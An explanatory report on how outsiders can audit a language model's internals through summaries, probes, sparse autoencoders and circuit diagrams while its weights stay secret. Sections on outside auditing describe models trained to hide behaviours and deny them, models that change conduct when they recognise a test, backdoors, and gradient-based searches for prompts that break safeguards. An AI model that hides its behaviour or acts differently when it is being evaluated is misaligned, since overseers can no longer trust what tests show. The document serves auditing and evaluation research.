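# Reporting on a model's internals while keeping its weights secure

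## What do weights, activations and summaries contain, and why are weights guarded?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Most of what distinguishes one model from another lies in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models online. Auditors, academic researchers and government testers want to know what happens inside these models, because a model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it produced them. Giving outsiders the weights would let them look, but anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the layout of its parts) can also run the model, and nobody can take back a copy. One possible compromise is a summary, a description of the model's internal activity that is much smaller than the activity itself.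 The company could share the summary while keeping the weights on its servers.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the last token is "cabinet", and the next word should be "are" rather than "is", to agree with "keys".

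The token's number in the vocabulary identifies its row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. At this stage the vector represents only the token itself, so it is the same in every sentence where the token appears.

The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer does not replace the vector but computes a correction and adds it. After the first layer the token's vector is

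x₁ = x₀ + a₁ + m₁

where x₀ is the embedding, a₁ comes from the layer's attention step and m₁ from its feed-forward step. The second layer does the same to x₁, and so on up the stack. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers receive what earlier ones computed only through it, which makes it a natural place to tap a model.

Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads. A head multiplies the vectors by matrices of weights to get a "query" for the current token, and a "key" and a "value" for that token and every token before it. It compares the query with each key by a dot product and turns the results into shares that add up to one. These shares determine how much of each token's value goes into the current vector. In the example, a head might give "keys" a large share and so add the information that the subject is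 plural to the vector for "cabinet".

The feed-forward step treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple function that makes many of them zero or close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the model's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If the computation has gone well, "are" has a higher probability than "is". The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

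### Weights, activations and gradients

All the matrices in this account consist of weights, which stay fixed after training and are the same for every user and prompt. The activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input: the vectors in the residual stream, the attention shares and the neurons' values. They exist only for a particular input, so they carry information about that input as well as about the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the learned parameters as implementing an algorithm that transforms the activations, step by step, into an output.

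Gradients are a third kind of number. They describe how a chosen quantity changes, usually the loss L, which measures the model's error on some text. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight w, the derivative ∂L/∂w, which is how fast L would change if w changed slightly. Training consists of computing gradients and moving each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation uses both the weights and a piece of text, so its result contains information about both. Testers can also take gradients with respect to the prompt to estimate which changes to the wording would most raise the probability of an answer that the model should refuse to give.

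Suppose a model has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers. In a standard design, each layer holds about 12 × 8,192² weights, or 805 million, and the whole stack holds about 64 billion. A full gradient has as many entries as there are weights. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 80 × 8,192 × 1,000 numbers in the residual stream, about 655 million, which fill 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. Nobody can read that many numbers, so even an engineer with full access has to work from summaries, and secrecy is only one reason for making them.

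### Kinds of access and kinds of summary

Specialists classify access to a model by what a person can see. Black-box access shows only the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the logits or the activations of one layer. White-box access gives full access to weights, activations and gradients. Even grey-box access is useful in practice. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator who sees next-token probabilities doesn't need to sample repeatedly to estimate an average, and can compute standard measures such as the Brier score, which compares stated probabilities with actual outcomes.

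The depth of an evaluator's access also doesn't determine which version of the model they examine. Bucknall and his co-authors want evaluators to have a version without safety training, so that they can measure the system's most dangerous capabilities. They also want evaluators to have an identifier confirming that the version under test is the one customers use. An arbitrary serial number would be enough, provided that the evaluator has reason to trust it.

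Summaries come in several forms, which the cabinet sentence can illustrate, roughly in order of how much they can express:

- A single score. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, might return 0.97 for "the subject is plural". An auditor might want such a score for deception.
- A feature list. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can name. The list for "cabinet" might contain "furniture", "plural subject" and "verb expected next", each with a strength.
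- A circuit diagram. This adds arrows to the features: "plural noun" at the token "keys" feeds "plural subject" at the token "cabinet", which in turn raises the logit of "are".
- A paragraph of text. A verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activations, might write that the model is keeping track of a plural subject and expects a plural verb.

The first form differs from the next two in where the concepts come from. With a probe, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for it in the activations, which Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability. Feature lists and circuit diagrams belong to what they call reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test the proposal. Researchers look for features spread across many neurons, rather than treating each neuron as a part, because they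 found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

All four forms discard nearly everything. A 200-word paragraph is about 1,200 bytes, roughly a millionth of the residual stream it might describe. The loss is harmless if the summary keeps what matters, but a reader can't judge that from the wording. Each illustration above sounds sensible but could be wrong about a given model. Researchers use the word "faithfulness" for how well a summary matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds.

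### Why owners guard the weights

The plainest motive for stealing weights is to avoid the cost of training a model. A report on securing model weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) quoted training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND reckoned at the time that anyone with stolen weights needed only computing power, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the structure of the weights. These prices are out of date, but training a model still costs far more than running it.

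Competition is a related motive, though it covers more than the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 report, distinguishes the weights from the techniques and design knowledge behind them. A rival that steals the weights has a working model at once, while one that steals a technique still has to build a model but, with enough computing power and skilled staff, can apply the technique to each new generation. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Companies also worry that others will imitate their models through ordinary use. According to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the leading laboratories keep even their older models closed partly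 because they fear distillation, the training of a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's behaviour.

A summary of a model's internals can reveal a useful technique to a competitor even if it doesn't expose the weights. The largest models' weights take up terabytes, too much to fit in a feature list or a page of text. RAND counted this size as an advantage for the defender because such a large transfer is easier to notice or block. But some of the most valuable techniques are short enough to describe in a summary. Participants in the 2026 study's expert workshop remarked that something as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call.

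The last reason to guard weights is to prevent misuse. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses those controls once other people hold the weights, and they can use further training to remove the model's built-in refusals. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing an open-weight model can weaken its protections while leaving its performance intact. They also hold that a system's risk depends on its use and surrounding safeguards as well as on whether its weights are open. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for models whose abilities would be dangerous without restrictions.

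Bucknall and colleagues write that owners have an incentive to keep activations private to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

### From RAND's levels to the commitments of 2026

The terms used to discuss weight security come from RAND's 2024 report. RAND staff interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights in nine categories, from guessed passwords to bribed employees, and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 most professionals looking for an easy target, SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, SL4 routine operations by capable states, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the best-equipped states. RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against SL5 attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take around five years.

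RAND observed that most work with a model does not require freely reading all its weights, so even authorised staff can use the weights through an interface without copying them. RAND included such interfaces among its measures from SL3 upwards. An outside auditor could in principle work the same way, perhaps with the help of secure enclaves, which are hardware meant to keep its contents hidden even from the machine's operator.

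Weight security has since become a standard part of developers' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the components shared by the twelve companies it compares. A policy may, however, recommend stronger security than the company commits to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of large research teams, it recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not commit to that level unilaterally. For the weapons risk, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3. For automated research, it plans to fund "moonshot" projects on defence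 against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* update page records in April 2026 that those projects had begun.

The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3, which is below the recommended level and would leave them vulnerable to attacks by states. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Reaching a model is less serious than copying its weights, but the group got in through a trusted third party, and an auditor with deep access would be another.

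### Why others want to look inside, and what they hide

Developers design the training process, and the model's mechanisms emerge from it. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers almost never understand how the resulting abilities work. A model can reach correct answers in unexpected ways. Researchers found image models that recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small transformer that used Fourier transforms to do modular addition (clock arithmetic), though people worked out its method only afterwards. Someone who knew how the image models worked might predict where they would fail, for instance on a fish in open water. Sharkey and colleagues therefore judge understanding of a network by whether knowledge of its mechanisms lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another concrete end such as better control. Testing only a model's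 outputs can miss these mechanisms, though people disagree about how much it misses.

Outside evaluators also need to keep some things secret from the company. If their test questions end up in a model's training data, a high score no longer shows that the model can handle unfamiliar problems. A company that runs the model on its own servers can record every question. This is why, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Questions about cyberattacks may also be dangerous if they leak. Evaluators need to protect their methods too. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI company would not need to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place.

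Bucknall and his co-authors state the conflict in terms of sets. Each party has a private set P, the information it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R, the information it may demand from the other. There is a mutual privacy problem when both overlaps contain something:

P(owner) ∩ R(evaluator) ≠ ∅ and P(evaluator) ∩ R(owner) ≠ ∅

The first overlap clearly contains activations and weights. The second is less obvious, because an owner doesn't really need to read the test questions. But the owner does want assurance that the evaluators are staying within the agreed limits and protecting what they receive. The simplest way to get it is to watch them work, which exposes the questions. Some companies offer to retain no data, but the evaluator may be unable to verify that they keep this promise.

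Anthropic's staff remarked after an early outside audit that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the approach in advance, which is a reasonable objection to so much secrecy on the evaluator's side. The three authors accept that owners often know best how to test their own models. They reply that deeper access would bring much of the same benefit while keeping the evaluators independent, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew. This assumes the company will grant deeper access, but the authors concede elsewhere in the paper that under voluntary arrangements, a company that dislikes the terms can walk away.

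Summaries do not remove the conflict between the company and the evaluator. Since activations exist only for a particular input, whoever summarises the model's handling of a secret test question needs both the question and the activations. Either the evaluator must reveal the question to the company or the company must reveal the activations to the evaluator, unless a trusted intermediary or special hardware keeps both secret. An evaluator who receives only the finished summary must also trust that it came from the right model. A company that offers summaries in place of its weights therefore has to establish how much people can learn from them about what the model computes, what they disclose about the model and about people's data, and who besides the company can check them.

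## How much can outsiders learn without seeing inside a model?

People outside a company can already learn a good deal about its model by sending it prompts and reading the answers. They can also study an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and assume the closed one works similarly. A published summary of a model's internals is worth its risks only if outsiders can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from these two methods.

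### The case against testing from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the main objections to relying on outputs alone. The most basic is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Auditors have to pick the prompts that seem relevant, and their results depend on that choice. One bad answer proves that a fault exists, but good answers to the tested prompts can't rule one out unless the auditor assumes something about how the model behaves on the rest. Testing outputs is weakest against faults with rare triggers, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase switches on.

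A developer who knows the test cases can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

Auditors with deeper access can use gradients to search for prompts that break a model's safeguards, or fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that safety training suppressed comes back. They can also examine what the model represents. Casper and his co-authors give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. An auditor who sees only outputs has to collect examples and look for pandering in them. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander in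 this way. The method is a little weaker than this example suggests. A classifier may fail because it is a poor classifier, and a capable model probably encodes what its users say about themselves, whether or not it panders to them.

When the paper appeared, the publicly known outside audits of leading models had used black-box access. Models have since become better at recognising tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post from a company that tests models for deception, treats this as a further reason to look inside. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may not behave well once people are using it.

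Apollo cites an experiment it ran with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning that the o3 model writes before it acts. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in writing. In Anthropic's analysis of its Mythos Preview model, written signs of test awareness appeared at a rate of 0.8%, while probes and a verbalizer pointed to unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5%. A later Anthropic study using a different verbalizer put unwritten awareness at 16%.

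The o3 result is good evidence that test awareness changes behaviour, but it required access to the model's written reasoning, not its activations. The argument for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's figures, which come from summaries whose accuracy is uncertain. Anthropic's steering experiments add some support. When its researchers suppressed internal patterns related to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, they saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo, which evaluates models before release and would itself benefit from deeper access, wants outside evaluators to be able to run the same experiments.

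### What questions alone can find

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and to deny it when asked. An automated investigator running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

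The best tools worked without access to the models' internals. With one, a helper model writes many different openings, the target continues each as plain text, and the investigator reads all the results. This raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered activations helped less. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker form of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Steering the models towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

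These results depend on the investigator as well as its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced the right evidence when tested alone but did not help the investigator, because it neglected them, lost the signal in noise or drew the wrong conclusion. A better investigator might get more from the same internals. The experiment also doesn't settle Apollo's concern, because the researchers trained the models to deny their behaviour but not to stop it during tests. The best tools require outsiders to give the model plain text to continue or to write the start of its reply, which a company that sells access through a chat window may not allow.

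The strongest result for black-box auditing comes from much smaller models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. In most of them they planted one known relationship, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes 6. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced it. In one condition, Astra had the weights in its prompt and no tools, and in another it could run calculations on the weights. In the last, it could run calculations and get predictions from the network, but without seeing the weights.

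Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it became unreliable. It wrote that it could not carry out the calculation it had planned, and described the network's behaviour around one average patient instead. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, and it did as well when given predictions as when given weights.

Liu and Yang also built a network with a social bias by lowering the recorded risk of women farmers over 65, as if some of their deaths had gone unreported. The table gives the results without tools when Astra was told to make its own choices where the task left something open. Under a plain instruction, Astra declined to look for the bias.

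| What Astra had | Relationship recovered, 3,457 weights | Relationship recovered, 38,401 weights | Biased group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 4 of 6 runs | not tested | 2 of 3 runs |
| Calculator and weights | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Calculator and predictions only | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

Liu and Yang conclude that a vendor would not need to disclose its weights for an audit of this kind. The conclusion seems right for such networks, though a language model may not be necessary either. A short search program with access only to predictions found the biased group in under a second, though it got the age limit slightly wrong. Its programmers, however, knew what sort of group to look for.

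In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same pair repeated the exercise with models trained on data from real patients in a large stroke trial. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs using predictions alone. It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those failures described real but small irregularities, but about 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor working from queries would therefore have to test each finding on the model before acting on it.

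The success does not carry over easily to language models. These clinical models take between 10 and 25 inputs, most of them yes-or-no facts about a patient, and their predictions mostly change smoothly, so a program can cover the range well by querying thousands of invented patients. The language model in the earlier example has 64 billion weights, more than a million times as many as the largest network here, but the bigger obstacle is that its input can be any text. The planted flaws also had simple forms, and Liu and Yang warn that their simulated results may not extend to other architectures or to problems of unknown form.

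### Studying an open model instead

Outsiders who can't see inside a closed model often study an open one instead, which works well for finding attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. Anyone can check such an attack by running it on the closed model, but an explanation of that model's inner workings is harder to check because the evidence comes from a different model.

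Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured how far such substitution can go. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on 3,270 true-or-false questions, each about a short passage. For every prompt x they computed the log-odds of the answer:

ℓ(x) = log P(true) − log P(false)

An outsider can learn one number about a model's internals from two output probabilities. Subtracting the log-probability of "false" from that of "true" gives the log-odds. Softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. The log-odds therefore equal the dot product of the model's final vector z and a fixed direction v, the difference between the output weights for "true" and "false".

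To measure reasons, the researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change:

Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i)

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" 20%, so the log-odds of "true" are 1.39. If deleting a sentence from the prompt brings both probabilities to 50%, the log-odds fall to zero and the sentence gets a score of 1.39. "Reasons" here means the parts of the prompt that affect the answer. Identifying them doesn't fully explain the mechanism.

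The researchers measured each pair of models' agreement on answers by the squared correlation (r²) of their log-odds, and their agreement on reasons by the r² of their deletion scores. An r² of 1 means that one model's numbers predict the other's exactly, up to a constant scale and offset. The median was 0.718 for answers and 0.451 for reasons. Shuffled scores gave 0.175 and repeated measurements gave at least 0.913, so agreement on reasons is above chance but far from complete. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, agreement on reasons fell to 0.168.

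The level of agreement is safer to rely on than the gap between the two medians. Across all the prompts, a typical model's deletion scores account for less than half of the variation in another's. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* said that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour, but the current version qualifies this. Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds on true statements and low log-odds on false ones, and this alone produces a high correlation. Among true statements, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for reasons. Among true statements that both models got right, the order reversed, with 0.214 for answers and 0.559 for reasons.

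Chlenski and colleagues also looked inside the open models. Attention was very similar across models, with a median r² of 0.904 for the average attention each sentence received. But one model's attention barely predicted which sentences mattered to another, as measured by deletion scores (median r² of 0.002). The geometry helps explain why the models' reasons differed. A deletion score depends on how far the deletion moves the final vector and on whether that movement is along v. The distance was similar across models (0.843), but the direction was much less so (0.201). An auditor who found matching attention patterns in two models would therefore have little reason to think they reached their answers in the same way.

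An open model can still be a fair guide to a closed one on some prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported the answer most strongly, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts the rate was 47%. These figures cover only questions with a few fixed answers, and the study leaves free-form text to later work. The study also excludes the Claude and GPT-5 families because they give users no output probabilities, so outsiders can't measure how good a substitute is for those models.

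### Small public versions of closed models

A stand-in from the same developer might match the model better. *Position: Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require one. Within three months of deploying a leading model, a company would have to publish the weights of an "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, trained on the same data and then distilled from the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the company Martian, estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of their estimate for training a leading model.

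Their evidence comes mainly from steering vectors, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In the usual method, which *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) follows, researchers run contrasting prompts through the small model and take the difference in activations as a vector s. They learn a matrix A and an offset p that turn the small model's activations into approximations of the large one's, then add As + p to the large model's activations. Oozeer, a co-author of the analog proposal, and others used a related method to move a vector that disables a backdoor from a model of half a billion parameters to models of 1.5 and 3 billion. In the larger models, the backdoor's success rate fell from about 100% to under 5%. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar success in steering an 8-billion-parameter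 Llama model with vectors from its 1- and 3-billion-parameter relatives.

These jumps in size are smaller than the proposal needs. *VERS* (2026) covers a more realistic one, from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 235 billion, which makes the small model 0.7% of the large one's size. A direction from the small model still shortened the large model's reasoning and reduced its expressions of doubt. The small model's verbalizer was less successful at explaining larger models. The researchers used it to describe the activations of models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, then rebuilt the activations from the descriptions. This recovered 33% to 39% of the variation, compared with 63% in the small model itself, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger models.

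Evidence on whether mechanisms carry over between models is also mixed. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) cites research that found similar algorithms across model sizes, though the components varied. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token in small models of four sizes. The heads developed in much the same way in every training run, but their positions in the network were less consistent. A circuit diagram of an analog might therefore show the large model's general algorithm correctly but identify the wrong components.

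*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more pessimistic about whether findings transfer between models. It reports that different models' representations had a similarity of 0.875, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the layers that process the input, but 0.274 in the late layers, where it locates reasoning. It predicts that findings about reasoning circuits will not transfer. The models compared had different architectures, so the result is weaker evidence against using an analog from the same family.

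Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviours may appear only at the largest scale, and that research on transfer is young. They also discuss the risks that an analog will expose details of the training data, help people misuse AI or take customers from the large model, and argue that its small size, the delay and a security review would limit all three. A harder problem for outsiders is that these transfer methods require access to the large model to fit the map between the two. The company could fit that map. An auditor with only the analog could develop a method on it, but could not show that a finding holds for the model customers use.

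### What a closed model lets researchers conclude

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research questions by the access they require. It defines a closed model as a service that takes in text and returns text by a hidden procedure. Researchers can use such a service to prove that something is possible, including that a product can cause a particular harm, and to produce solutions that people can check for themselves, such as mathematical proofs. A closed model is also the right thing to study for questions about how a product affects its users.

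Claims that reach beyond the outputs at hand are harder to support. The authors identify three obstacles:

- Versions change. OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March to June 2023 changed the models' accuracy at recognising prime numbers by as much as 60%. Companies also withdraw old versions altogether.
- The service contains more than a language model. Hidden instructions, filters or web search may be responsible for a result.
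- Text leaves out useful information. To see whether a model has a grasp of the physical world, a researcher might ask whether it finds it likelier that a camper would stuff a sweater with leaves than with water to make a pillow. That requires the probabilities of both words, not just the word the model picked.

Michaelov and colleagues judge that closed models can support evaluation, comparison and the study of behaviour "only in principle", if someone removes the relevant obstacles. They rule out mechanistic research on closed models. Even open weights are only sometimes enough for mechanistic research, since some questions also require the training data.

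A company could remove much of this difficulty without publishing anything about the model's internals. It could keep fixed versions available, offer the language model without the added filters and instructions, and return the probabilities of words the researcher chooses. Detailed output scores like these can, however, reveal something about the weights. Researchers would then have a stable model to test, but still no direct evidence of how it reaches its answers.

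## How faithful are feature lists and circuit diagrams?

A company could supply some of that evidence without releasing its weights by publishing summaries of the model's activations.

### Single numbers and probes

The smallest summaries are statistics such as entropy, norm and effective dimension. Entropy measures how evenly probability spreads over a set of options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The norm is the length of an activation vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Effective dimension estimates how many independent directions a collection of activations varies in. One common formula uses the variances λᵢ along the collection's principal directions:

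D = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If three directions have equal variance, D is 3. If one direction accounts for 98% of the variance and two others for 1% each, D is about 1.04.

Statistics such as activation norm and entropy can flag unusual activity. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discarded tokens whose activations had a norm more than 20 times the average. Almost all of them were the first token of a text. But these statistics don't identify what the model represents. A model that gives "are" a probability of 90% and "is" 10% has the same entropy as one that gives "are" 10% and "is" 90%.

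A probe score does concern a particular concept. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation vector, and w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns any sum into a value between 0 and 1. In the earlier cabinet example, a sum of 3.5 would give the score of 0.97 for "the subject is plural".

Training a probe finds a direction that separates the labelled examples, whether or not the model uses that direction. Suppose two entries of the vector are both +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers read only one of them. A probe on the other entry would be right every time, yet changing that entry would have no effect on the model's choice of verb. Sharkey and colleagues say that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables. A high score for "deception" might reflect a topic that often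 comes up in deceptive text. To find out whether the model uses the direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and see whether the output changes.

A probe can also do well on its test without isolating the concept. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for neurons that detect particular pairs of adjacent words. The neurons they selected scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated each neuron most strongly contained the intended pair in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for features from a trained dictionary.

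### Sparse autoencoders

A model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, an idea called superposition. This would explain the neurons with mixed responses. If only a few concepts are active at any one token, however, a second network may be able to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of active features and rebuilds the vector from the list. In one common version, it first computes a strength for every feature, with many more features than the vector has entries:

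z = W_enc x

It sets negative strengths to zero and keeps only the k largest:

a = TopK(ReLU(z))

It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the active features' directions, which are the columns of a second matrix:

x̂ = W_dec a

Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss over many activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

Other versions have no fixed k and add a penalty for active features to the loss.

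Researchers label the features after this procedure finds them, often by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. These labels can be wrong even when the features are sound. In *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic study, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) initially labelled a feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could check arithmetic features on every two-digit addition problem, but nobody can run an equivalent check on a feature for refusal or deception.

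The usual measure of how well the rebuilt vectors match the originals is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. Take four activations with two entries each: (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each has a squared length of 10² + 1² = 101, so the total variation is 404. Suppose a summary keeps the first entry and replaces the second with zero. Each reconstruction is then off by 1, the squared errors add up to 4, and the fraction explained is 1 − 4/404, or 99.0%.

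Suppose also that the first entry represents the topic and the second represents whether the subject is plural. If the model is choosing between "are" and "is", and its log-odds for "are" equal three times the second entry, the original activations give "are" a probability of 95% for plural subjects and 5% for singular ones. The reconstructions give it 50% for both, because the summary has lost all the information the model uses to choose the verb, even though it explains 99% of the variance.

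This sort of loss happens in real models too. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which researchers inserted the reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4. GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of its computing power. Other researchers could partly predict the reconstruction errors in such experiments from the original activations, so the errors aren't purely random, and the autoencoders may be systematically missing some kinds of information.

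The feature list also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tended to lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while ones trained on chat text had one. An auditor who finds no such feature in a company's list therefore can't conclude that the model lacks the concept.

### From features to circuit diagrams

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the model but doesn't explain how the model computes them. A transcoder comes closer. It has the same structure but imitates a feed-forward step: it reads the step's input and predicts its output. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of their own layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ adds up the contributions from all layers so far:

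ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^(ℓ′), summed over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Swapping every feed-forward step for the transcoder's prediction produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention steps but does the rest of its computation with features. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, so errors can build up. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* reports this buildup in a vision model.

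 Performance in this 2026 study stayed close to the original's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced all of them.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the errors and draw an attribution graph, which is a detailed circuit diagram:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention shares, the scaling factors it uses to normalise vectors, and its feed-forward outputs.
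2. They hold the attention shares and scaling factors fixed, and add to each layer the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction. The corrected model now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
3. They draw a node for each input token, active feature and likely output token. Each correction becomes an error node, which feeds later nodes but has no inputs of its own.
4. They draw an arrow from node s to node t with strength a_s × w_(s→t), the activation of s times the weight connecting it to t. A feature's incoming arrows add up to its total input.
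5. They prune the nodes and arrows with little influence on the output.

In the cabinet example, "plural noun" at "keys" might have an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to "plural subject" at "cabinet", contributing 3. If error nodes contribute another 1, a quarter of the input to "plural subject" is unexplained. The exact match in step 2 is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections guarantee a match however poor the transcoder is.

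Pruning removes more of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. The score measures how much of the nodes' input comes from something other than errors. Researchers then group similar features by hand to make the diagram readable.

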